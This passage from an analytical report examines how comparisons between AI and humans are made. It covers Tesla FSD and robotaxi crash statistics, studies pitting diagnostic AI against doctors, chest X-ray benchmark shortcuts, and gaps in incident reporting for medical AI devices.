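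FSD would show a 1.8-fold advantage without any real benefit if the miles people choose for it were a little over half as risky as other miles on the same type of road. That difference is large but not absurd, since Tesla's own figures show a threefold gap between highways and other roads. Nobody outside Tesla has the data to measure how much the risk differs. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

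Tesla's newer European figures have the same structure. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* gives Tesla's figure of 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas, over more than 100 million km in five countries between April and August 2026. FSD cars had 12 collisions and manually driven ones had 627. With only 12 FSD collisions, chance alone leaves the ratio uncertain, between about 2.3 and 7.9. EVwire writes that Reuters independently verified these counts, but Reuters attributes them to Tesla.

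An earlier set of European figures also shows the effect of road type. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese report from July, gives an overall advantage of 5.2. FSD had driven 41.9 million km on motorways without a major collision. On other roads it had six collisions in 23.8 million km, and the advantage was only 2.8. Matta's *150 vs. 1* makes a cruder comparison that leaves out distance, reporting one FSD collision off the motorways in Belgium against 150 in manually driven Teslas.

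RDW used a similar baseline for its approval. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW compared test cars running FSD in Europe with the most recent Tesla models without it, validated the way Tesla collected the data and made more than 1,000 test runs of its own. This avoids the problem of old cars, but RDW has not published the results, citing commercial secrecy. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that Norway's road authority, which has seen data from the Dutch assessment, told drivers that Tesla's public statistics make the cars look safer than those data do. RDW concluded only that FSD is "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", a more modest claim than Tesla's.

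EU member states may vote on wider approval of Full Self-Driving on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

### The driver's share of the result

Even a perfect comparison within Tesla's fleet would measure people supervising FSD against people driving without it. Tesla's executives have nevertheless described the result as a comparison between the software and human drivers. When a supervising driver prevents a crash, FSD's crash rate improves. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen footage of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks.

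Tesla tracks how often drivers intervene. Screens in the Utah office where staff label its training videos showed the miles between interventions, and one former employee said the number went up and down "like the stock market" with no consistent improvement. This is one person's recollection, and the measure has the same weaknesses as California's disengagement reports. Still, it would be a better indicator of how the system drives unsupervised than the collision rate, and Tesla leaves it out of its safety report.

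Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence dashboard it prepared for European regulators, reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America occurred within seven seconds after a warning from the driver-monitoring system. Tesla presents this as proof that drivers were paying attention. If they were, they deserve some of the credit for the low collision rate.

Musk has used Tesla's safety statistics to argue for less supervision. At the November 2025 shareholder meeting, he said Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while FSD drove, and would look closely at the statistics before allowing it. Six months later, Tesla still did not allow texting. The statistics come from drivers whom Tesla requires to watch the road, so they cannot show what would happen if drivers looked at their phones.

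### Late and redacted crash reports

The reports Tesla must file under NHTSA's order could provide an independent check on its telemetry, but NHTSA opened an audit in October 2025 after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asks about system outages, faulty communication modules in the cars and data sources that had failed to identify crashes as intended. It also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people.

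The letter asks for explanations and makes no finding of wrongdoing. But late reports make a fleet look safer until they arrive, as late insurance claims do. The faults may also affect Tesla's published crash rates if those rates use the same data. Koopman considers any Tesla claim based on crash rates suspect until NHTSA finishes its inquiry. He points to the Benavides lawsuit, in which Tesla said it did not have a report of a severe crash, although the car had sent one.

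Other companies redact some details from their crash reports, but Tesla has routinely redacted the narratives and other key facts of crashes involving its driver assistance. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in which Tesla had reported that one of the systems was engaged. Without the narratives, outsiders cannot judge what the system did before the impact or whether the driver tried to correct it.

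Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised most of these problems in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They asked whether the agency had evaluated the sevenfold and tenfold claims or requested the underlying data, and why it allowed the redactions. They also asked it to require companies to report mileage and the methods behind any public safety claim. NHTSA had earlier referred Reuters' questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission, which polices misleading advertising, declined to comment.

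The senators suggested that Tesla may have chosen the mismatched crash data intentionally. Tesla describes the choice on its website, which is some evidence against an intent to deceive. But Reuters published the airbag correction in May 2026, and a ninefold claim in November is too large to have included it. Tesla has had time to fix the comparison since the correction was published, whatever its original reason for choosing the data.

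### Claims that Tesla's robotaxis crash more than people

Tesla's critics have made some of the same mistakes in the opposite direction. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin between the service's launch in June 2025 and mid-January 2026. The robotaxis had driven an estimated 800,000 miles, so they crashed about once per 57,000 miles. Gioino compared this with two human rates: one minor collision per 229,000 miles, from Tesla's safety report, and one crash per 500,000 miles, attributed to NHTSA. The robotaxis crashed four times as often as people by the first rate and more than eight times as often by the second.

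Neither human rate is a suitable comparison. The figure of 229,000 miles is probably Tesla's "US average" for minor collisions, which Tesla estimates from its own fleet. The figure of 500,000 miles is close to the national rate for police-reported crashes, but the comparison should count crashed vehicles, and human drivers have one per 305,000 miles. Correcting this alone reduces "eight times" to about five.

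The remaining gap depends on very minor collisions. Of the five newest crashes in Gioino's count, two involved a robotaxi reversing into an object at 1 or 2 mph, one was a collision with a truck at 4 mph, and one was a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla. In the fifth, a robotaxi drove into a fixed object at 17 mph. An ordinary driver might report only the fifth to police.

The insurance institute's researchers judged 22% of earlier robotaxi crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable. If the same share applied to Tesla's crashes, about 3 would count, compared with the 2.5 expected at the human rate the institute used for Austin. The true share is probably higher, because companies no longer have to report some of the most trivial contacts. If half were reportable, the robotaxis would have crashed nearly three times as often as people. There are too few crashes to distinguish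 well between these possibilities.

The mileage estimate extrapolates from 700,000 "paid miles". If that figure leaves out driving between rides, the true crash rate is lower than estimated. But safety monitors rode in the cars during this period, and any crashes they prevented make the software look safer than it is. Crashes reported at low speed may also have caused injuries. Tesla first listed a 2 mph collision in July 2025 as property damage only, and later changed the report to show that someone had gone to hospital.

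In more recent data on cars without monitors, Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September 2026, or about 12 per million. The headline that Tesla's robotaxis have become "less safe than humans" has the same weakness as Gioino's comparison, because many of these crashes were contacts that most human drivers would never report.

Tesla's robotaxis are better compared with Waymo's, because both companies report crashes under the same federal order. Waymo's cars had 372 crashes in about 50 million miles in the insurance institute's data, or 7.4 per million. Tesla's rate is about 60% higher, even though Waymo was then reporting trivial contacts that companies may now leave out. However, the institute had removed from Waymo's count some incidents that were not really crashes, and the two fleets drove in different cities. The higher rate is a reason for concern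 about Tesla's robotaxis, but it doesn't show that they crash more than people do.

Motorhead found five reports of Tesla robotaxi crashes that happened while a remote operator was steering, three of them since the monitors left, yet Tesla had listed the automated system as engaged in all five. Counting these crashes as software errors in one sense overstates the software's errors, because a person was steering. A crash rate for the whole service should still include them, since in four of the five the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took over.

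## Controlled tests of AI against doctors

Unlike crash comparisons, which compare one group's trips with another's, medical studies can give an AI system and a group of doctors the same cases and mark every answer, so neither side's failures go unreported. The researchers' choice of cases, working conditions and marking criteria can still give one side an advantage. Several tests since 2025 have found that AI diagnoses patients better than doctors do, by margins from a few percentage points to a factor of four, and these choices explain part of that range.

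### The study in Science

The broadest of these tests appeared in the journal *Science* in April 2026. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models in six experiments. The first five used a preview version of o1 and written cases, while the sixth used o1 itself and the records of real emergency patients.

| Experiment | Cases | AI result | Doctors' result |
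|---|---|---|---|
| Published puzzle cases | 143 | Correct diagnosis on its list in 78.3% | Lower, on 101 of the cases |
| Teaching cases, scored on written reasoning | 20 | Full marks for 78 of 80 answers | Full marks for 28 of 80 (senior doctors) and 16 of 72 (trainees) |
| Decisions about treatment and next steps | 5 | Median score 89% | 34%, or 41% with help from GPT-4 |
| Unpublished diagnostic cases | 6 | Median score 97% | 74%, or 76% with help from GPT-4 |
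| Estimating the probability of a disease | 5 | Similar to GPT-4 | Much more varied estimates |
| Emergency patients, at triage | 76 | Correct or very close in 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

Only the emergency experiment compared the model with doctors taking part in the new study. The human figures in the other five experiments came from earlier studies, including one in which 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated probabilities. Reusing old results is reasonable, but it means that graders marked the model's answers separately from the doctors', presumably knowing whose they were. If they marked the model slightly more generously, it would seem more capable than it was. This could matter where the gap was small, though it could hardly explain one as wide as 89% against 34%.

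The study's summary states that the model outperformed doctors in every experiment, which is too strong. On the six unpublished cases, the model scored about 20 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 41 points.

On the teaching cases, the model's advantage over the doctors depended on what was scored. The scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning, so a doctor who considers a diagnosis but doesn't write down why loses points. The model far outscored the doctors on this scale. The researchers also checked how many dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses each side named at the start of the same cases, and the model did not do significantly better on that measure.

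### Emergency patients

An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the emergency experiment in more detail. The researchers picked patients at random from two weeks of admissions to general medicine or medical intensive care at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. They copied the text of each record at triage, after the emergency doctor's examination and on admission. At each stage, o1, the older model GPT-4o and two doctors listed the most likely diagnoses.

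Two other doctors read the whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis, then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. To hide differences in style, software reduced every list to at most five plainly worded diagnoses, which also stopped the AI from winning by writing more. One grader could not tell the source of 84% of the lists, and the other could not tell for 94%.

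| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right about 9 more patients than the better of the two doctors. On admission, it was right about 2 more, while the two doctors differed by 7. With only two doctors, the size of the AI's lead depends heavily on which doctors the researchers recruited.

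Both comparison doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors. This choice makes some sense because all the patients went on to medical wards or intensive care, where internists often work out the final diagnosis. But emergency doctors are the natural comparison for the first two stages, and the study does not show how they would have done.

A more basic objection is that the triage nurse decides how soon a patient needs a doctor, not what disease the patient has. The emergency doctor then has to decide whether the patient is in danger and needs treatment at once. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate management and where the patient should go next, and they call the experiment a proof of concept that needs prospective trials. They also dropped the word "superhuman", which was in the title and conclusions of the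 2024 version.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) had a less cautious headline. The patients were real, but neither the model nor the comparison doctors met them, and nobody acted on the answers. Nurses and doctors who had examined the patients wrote everything the model read. By the admission stage, the text included the admitting team's own assessment and plan, so the model's 81.6% score partly reflects conclusions other doctors had already reached. The comparison doctors had the same help, so the comparison was fair in this respect, but the score is weak evidence of how well an AI would perform without those people.

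### How the choice of cases affects the result

The fourfold gap comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft study that used much stranger cases. It turned 304 published case conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive puzzles in which a doctor or an AI asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, manages this process using existing language models. With OpenAI's o3, it solved 80% of the cases, compared with an average of 20% for a group of US and UK doctors.

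The journal prints such cases because they puzzled doctors, and choosing cases that are hard for one side favours the other. Suppose doctors and an AI each misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. If an editor publishes the 100 cases the doctors got wrong, the AI will solve about 90 of them and the doctors none, although both are equally good overall. The journal's selection is much milder, since doctors eventually solved the cases, but it also favours the AI.

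The answers to published cases may also have been in a model's training data. Brodeur and colleagues tested for this with the same journal's puzzles. The o1 preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% of later ones. The difference was not significant, but the percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest effect. Their six unpublished cases avoid this problem.

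Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested AI on more ordinary illnesses. Their system, MIRA, combines GPT-4o with o1-preview, which handles planning. In a simulated hospital record system, it questions a patient played by another AI, orders tests, makes a diagnosis and prescribes treatment. The cases came from the same Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019 and covered eight conditions, including appendicitis and pneumonia. On 311 cases, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors and 71.1% for a group with mixed experience.

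The researchers kept only hospital stays in which the emergency department's diagnosis matched the one at discharge, because they wanted cases that could be solved with the information available on the first day. This excluded patients whom emergency doctors had first misdiagnosed, so the original doctors had, by definition, a perfect score on the remaining stays. The study's doctors scored 78.1% on a sample of the same stays, so the simulation was probably harder for people than the real task. The test also can't show whether MIRA would catch the mistakes emergency doctors make, which is where a second opinion would help most.

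In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's reviewers complained about the removal of ambiguous cases. The authors replied that their manual review had dropped only 26 of 600 cases, all because the data lacked essential information, such as a chest scan. That is a fair defence of the manual review, but the earlier matching step had already removed many of the patients whose illness was unclear at first.

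The main tests in both studies left out patients who went home. Every patient tested was ill enough for a hospital bed, so the main results could not show whether an AI suspects serious disease too readily. After a reviewer raised this, Ferber and colleagues partly addressed it with a separate experiment on 80 cases of pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. MIRA admitted everyone who needed admission, but also 9 of the 42 patients who should have gone home.

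### Conditions and comparison doctors

In the Microsoft study, the doctors worked without colleagues, search engines or reference works. Doctors faced with a rare disease would normally look it up or ask a specialist, so the human baseline doesn't reflect practice in a real clinic, although banning web searches makes sense when the answers are online. The fourfold gap is therefore between the AI and generalists working from memory, and it would presumably be smaller if the doctors had their usual help.

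Ferber and colleagues gave the AI and the doctors the same simulated patient and the same tools, but identical conditions can still favor one side. The doctors had to interview the patient by typed chat and tick boxes in an unfamiliar program, which one reviewer called a task "optimized for an AI agent not a human". A doctor in a real emergency room can see that someone is pale or in pain. Text removes that information for both sides, but only the doctors are used to having it. Brodeur and colleagues also list the restriction to text as a limitation of their study.

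The simulated patient was also unusually helpful. Its answers came from histories that doctors had written up afterwards, and a reviewer compared it to a perfect historian, clearer and more logical than real patients. In response, the researchers checked 933 conversations and found none in which it gave away the diagnosis. They also pointed out that any unnatural clarity was available to both the doctors and MIRA. These responses address leaks, but not how MIRA would perform with a confused or contradictory patient.

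The size of MIRA's lead depended on which doctors it was compared with. The first version of the study used only the mixed group of four trainees, a radiologist and a specialist in blood disorders and cancer. One of the trainees had only just passed the licensing exam. After reviewers objected, the researchers added the four board-certified doctors, who had 7 to 11 years of experience. MIRA led the first group by 16.7 points and the second by 9.7. None of the ten doctors was certified in emergency medicine, because Germany, where the researchers recruited them, has no such specialty.

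Human baselines in tests of AI are often weak. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 baselines for how researchers designed them, recruited people, ran the tests, analysed the results and documented the process. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Ferber and colleagues do well on documentation because they report each doctor's experience, but their sample of ten doctors is small.

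A second study in Nature that June had a larger human group. It tested AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, against 21 primary care doctors in 100 scenarios that each ran over several visits, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). Nature Asia reports that AMIE matched the doctors in reasoning about how to manage patients, and that its treatments and tests were more precise and its plans followed clinical guidelines more closely.

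The guideline result is the least surprising. Topol explains in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that the researchers designed the scenarios around UK guidance, and that AMIE drew on the full text of more than 600 guidelines when it wrote its plans. Quick access to guidelines is a real advantage of software, but a test that scores agreement with guidelines rewards that advantage directly and gives less credit for recognizing when a patient is an exception.

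The published scores probably understate what current AI would achieve on the same tests, because the models tested date from 2024 or 2025 and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Topol names Gemini 1.5 Flash as the model behind AMIE's conversations, and the other studies used GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

### Errors that earn no penalty

The first version of Ferber and colleagues' study used a scoring rule that made doctors look implausibly bad. The researchers measured how many of a patient's existing medicines MIRA and the doctors each prescribed on admission. MIRA was instructed to list every drug, while some doctors wrote "continue home meds", a common shorthand in emergency departments. The shorthand earned no marks, and MIRA scored 94.6% and the doctors 5.1%.

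A reviewer objected that this gap measured obedience to a prompt rather than clinical skill. The researchers replied that they had asked the doctors to prescribe the medicines individually, but they changed the scoring rule to give the shorthand full credit. Under the new rule, the board-certified group departed from the hospital record in only 11.5% of decisions. These were different doctors, so the results are not strictly comparable, but most of the original gap clearly came from the scoring.

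Needless tests are harder to score. MIRA ordered 51.1% of the blood tests the hospital had originally run, while the board-certified doctors ordered 28.3%. Ferber and colleagues treat closeness to the hospital's choices as a good sign, and their main measure penalises an extra test twice as heavily as a missing one. MIRA came closer to those choices on blood tests and scans. But if the hospital ran more blood tests than it needed, a doctor who ordered only the useful ones would look worse than an AI that ordered them all.

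One reviewer saw the same figures as a sign of expensive habits that could lead to incidental findings and unnecessary treatment. The researchers replied that the additional tests were cheap blood tests and that MIRA did not order more scans than the doctors. This reply is good on cost but weaker on harm. The simulation returns "N/A" for any test the hospital never ran, so a needless test of this kind can't produce a false alarm that sends a healthy patient for a biopsy. Microsoft's study handled cost better because it tracked the estimated cost of each diagnosis alongside its accuracy.

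These tests also mostly do not score the harm that a confident wrong answer could cause. In Brodeur and colleagues' emergency experiment, a list of five diagnoses counted as a success if it contained the right one, or one very close to it, in any position. If a patient had a tear in the aorta, a list that put a heart attack first and the tear fifth would count as a success, even though the blood thinners used for a heart attack could kill that patient. The same rule applied to the doctors, so it need not favour the AI, but the AI's score of 67.1% does not measure how often following its first suggestion would have been safe.

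Ferber and colleagues scored treatment, but they compared procedures and adherence to guidelines only in cases that both MIRA and the doctors had diagnosed correctly. The accuracy figures imply that MIRA misdiagnosed 38 of the 311 patients and the board-certified doctors misdiagnosed 68. The comparisons leave out the treatment these patients would have received after a wrong diagnosis. This hides more of the doctors' errors than of MIRA's, but nobody knows whose errors would have done more harm.

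In a separate safety check of 56 of MIRA's patients, a doctor found no serious drug interactions, allergy mismatches or unsafe opioid prescriptions, but did find three duplicated orders that were clinically reasonable but poorly explained. This is encouraging, though finding no cases among 56 patients is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which would be far too high for a system that treated thousands of people.

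### Reference standards made by doctors

All these scores depend on a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct, and doctors made most of the standards in these studies. If the reference is wrong for 50 patients out of 1,000, an AI that is always right would score 95%, while one that copied the reference, including its mistakes, would score 100%. The comparison doctors also lose marks whenever they are right and the reference is wrong.

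Brodeur and colleagues reduced this problem by having the graders read records of later visits, which can reveal that an early diagnosis was mistaken. Those records also have gaps, because doctors seldom find a disease that nobody looked for. The two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before they discussed their differences, so grading involved a good deal of judgement. They did not know who had written each list, so their disagreement probably made the results less precise without favouring the AI or the doctors.

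Ferber and colleagues used the hospital's discharge diagnosis as their reference. A doctor reviewed the full data for 90 randomly chosen cases and judged every diagnosis correct. That makes large errors in the reference unlikely, although confirming a recorded diagnosis is easier than reaching it independently.

Treatment is harder to score because several choices may be acceptable. A reviewer asked why experienced doctors had still departed from the hospital record in 11.5% of decisions about existing medicines, and suggested two explanations. There may have been several good options, in which case the scoring penalised doctors for reasonable choices, or the simulation may have given them too little information to represent the real task well. Either problem would make an AI that reproduces the hospital's past habits look better than it is.

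High agreement with doctors suggests that an AI would mostly do what doctors already do. That is useful for routine work, such as copying a patient's medicines into a new record. Agreement cannot show that the AI is safer than doctors, because the scoring counts every departure from their decisions as an error, even when the AI is right. A 99% agreement rate also does not show whether the remaining 1% are harmless differences or fatal mistakes.

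In Ferber and colleagues' study, software also did much of the grading. GPT-4o judged whether diagnoses matched the reference. MIRA runs on GPT-4o too, so a reviewer worried that the judge might be biased towards answers in its own style. A doctor checked 200 of these judgements and agreed with 96.5% of them. In 37 cases for which the doctor graded both MIRA's answer and a human's, GPT-4o showed no sign of favouring MIRA, though so few cases can rule out only a large bias.

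### Chest X-ray questions answered without the X-rays

The way a reference standard is built can also leave clues to the answers in the questions. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Mirage* with ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only language model on the practice questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions, it beat all the leading image-reading models they tested, and it beat the radiologists' average score by more than 10%.

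The likely explanation is how the questions were written. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn written radiology reports into questions with four possible answers, without using the images. If correct answers tend to be worded differently from wrong ones, or if some findings are usually the correct choice, a model can learn this from the more than 500,000 practice questions. Radiologists reviewed samples of the questions and removed many faults, but people reading questions one at a time are unlikely to notice a statistical pattern across the set.

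Pal and colleagues reported that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored 83.8% on questions about 200 cases. They described this as the first time AI had consistently surpassed experts at interpreting chest X-rays. The "radiologists" in the comparison were three trainees, who scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on the same cases. The trainees had no comparable chance to learn the question writer's habits.

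The newer result undermines that conclusion because if a model can beat the trainees without seeing the X-rays, beating them on these questions is not good evidence of reading X-rays better. The result does not show that MedGemma ignored the images, and Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

Asadi and colleagues found the same problem in six other sets of questions. Without any images, the four leading models they tested kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The researchers propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. On three sets, this removed about three-quarters of the questions. On one of those sets, which covers microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

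The 15.4% score is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five answers. The filter introduces a selection effect because it removes easy questions and lucky guesses and keeps questions on which the text alone misled the model. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the filtered scores only to compare models that went through the filter together. Comparing 15.4% with a doctor's score on the full set would be a mistake, as was treating the unfiltered scores as proof that the models were better at reading images.

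## Medical AI in use: missed cases, incident reports and trials

When a hospital uses an AI on its own patients, nobody can check every answer as they could in a test on fixed cases, so a mistake is counted only if someone discovers it. If the tool wrongly flags a healthy patient, further tests usually reveal the error soon afterwards. But a sick patient whom the tool clears goes home, and the illness may be diagnosed much later at another hospital, or never.

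### Patients whom nobody checks

Verification bias arises when only some cases, usually the flagged ones, receive the follow-up that would show whether the tool was right. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. It flags 500, including 60 with cancer, and clears the other 9,500. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, is 60%, but the figure a hospital would calculate depends on which patients it follows up.

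| People followed up | Known cancers | Caught by the tool | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged people only | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Flagged people, plus 10 with missed cancers who return with symptoms | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| Everyone | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Small spot checks would not reveal the problem. If the hospital retested 200 of the cleared people at random, it would on average find fewer than one of the 40 missed cancers. The tool's maker could also truthfully advertise that 99.6% of the people it clears have no cancer, but that is only slightly higher than the 99% of all people screened who have no cancer.

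Doctors' missed cases go unrecorded in the same way, so the direction of the bias depends on who decided which patients were followed up. In old screening records, radiologists decided who had a biopsy. If a study counts only the cancers found through those biopsies, the radiologists' sensitivity is 100% by definition, and an AI tested on the same records can at best match that.

Adding interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round, changes the comparison between AI and radiologists. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a commercial system gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening and to 44.5% of the interval cancers. If screening finds 70% of all cancers, roughly the share that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports for Germany's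 programme, the AI would have given its top score to 79% of all cancers, compared with the 70% radiologists found. This doesn't show that the AI is better, because the threshold for a top score is much lower than the threshold for recalling a woman for further tests. A similar system used in Sweden gives its top score to about a tenth of women, while radiologists there recall about 2%.

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of AI mistakes in reading mammograms, found that two of six studies reporting error rates counted only cancers found at screening. The other four also counted cancers found during 12 or 24 months of follow-up.

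Longer follow-up lowers the measured sensitivity of both AI and radiologists because more later cancers count as misses. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first radiologist's was 43.7%, while the AI wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women. Some of the cancers had probably not been visible on the mammogram. Radiologists in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the earlier images of 119 Swiss interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37. Counting every later cancer as a miss therefore makes both the AI and the radiologists look worse than they were, but it applies the same rule to both.

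### Reports to the US regulator

The main public record of problems with AI medical products on sale in the United States has been MAUDE, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) database of adverse-event reports. Manufacturers, importers and institutions such as hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

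Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 incident reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023 in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Most concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar meter with a phone app, whose product categories account for 63% of the reports. They also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four largest product categories contain only 776, or 82%. By either figure, the database contains almost no reports on most AI devices.

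The many reports about the two products do not show that they are unusually dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device. Babic and colleagues also suggest that the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

The lack of reports about other devices is partly due to the database having only three types of event: malfunction, injury and death. Many AI errors fit none of them. Suppose software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. That is not a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but a report about one patient cannot show this. Nor can such a report show that a tool works worse for one ethnic group, or gets worse as a hospital's patients change. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless,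 and nobody has to report that.

The database also has errors that make AI look worse than it was. Its two deaths both involved users of the blood-sugar meter, and each was reported either as unrelated or with no sign that the device was involved. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the mistake to a human analyst, but the event remained in the database as an injury linked to the device. Other "malfunctions" came from users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. Outsiders often cannot identify these errors because so much information is missing. None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting it was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports for medical devices in general.

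Newer studies show that little can be concluded from an absence of reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 devices, and only 52 had any report in MAUDE. Yet manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and about half of those (22) had no report or notice in either source. The search may have missed some reports that used a different product name.

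*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found incident reports for 5.2% of AI devices, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. This could mean that AI devices are safer, but it could equally mean that fewer of their failures are reported, because a wrong prediction is harder to recognise than a broken pump.

Incident reports can also increase for reasons other than greater danger. A Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, examined TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and has received at least 100 since. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the reports are unconfirmed, and without the number of operations nobody can say whether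 the rate per operation rose. According to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the system's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi, and that no credible evidence links its AI to any injury. The same investigation found at least 1,401 reports involving AI devices, of which at least 115 mentioned a problem with software or algorithms.

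Other countries' records are no better for this purpose. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most do not mark which devices use AI, so researchers have to identify them by name first. In the United States, the FDA launched a single reporting platform in March 2026 and scheduled it to replace MAUDE that May, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*. Faster publication will help researchers, but the launch did not change what companies have to report, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). Companies can therefore still leave out wrong predictions that they did not have to report before.

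### Harm that hospitals do not report

No comparable national database lists doctors' mistakes. Hospitals' incident systems depend on staff filing reports, and the US inspector general's chart review found that these systems captured only half of the harm to Medicare patients. That figure covers all harm, including harm not caused by error, such as an unforeseeable drug reaction. The capture rate for doctors' mistakes alone could be lower, because a missed diagnosis often looks like the natural course of the disease.

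Hospital records of harm caused by staff and FDA reports of harm caused by AI are both incomplete, but researchers have measured how much is missing only for the hospital records. If hospitals record half of the harm their staff cause and the FDA receives reports of a tenth of the harm AI causes, an AI exactly as harmful as the staff would appear to cause 80% less harm. The one-tenth figure is hypothetical, because no one has done the equivalent chart review for AI devices. *From model failure to system harm*, a review from September 2026, concludes that reports filed after devices go on sale give no reliable estimate of how often AI harms patients.

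Errors by doctors and by AI also often happen to the same patient. If a radiologist trusts software that wrongly marks a scan as normal, the hospital's records will probably list the missed tumour as the radiologist's mistake, if they list it at all. This is the shift of blame that Elish described in aviation. Comparing the number of incident reports about AI with the number about doctors is close to worthless, although the reports are useful for finding out how medical AI can fail.

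### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can avoid relying on reports by checking an AI's predictions against what happened to every patient. The history of Epic Systems' sepsis model shows how much difference this makes, and why even a complete check can contain gaps. Epic, which makes hospital record software, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

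Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, an outside evaluation in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63, well below the performance reported earlier. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external evaluations with AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

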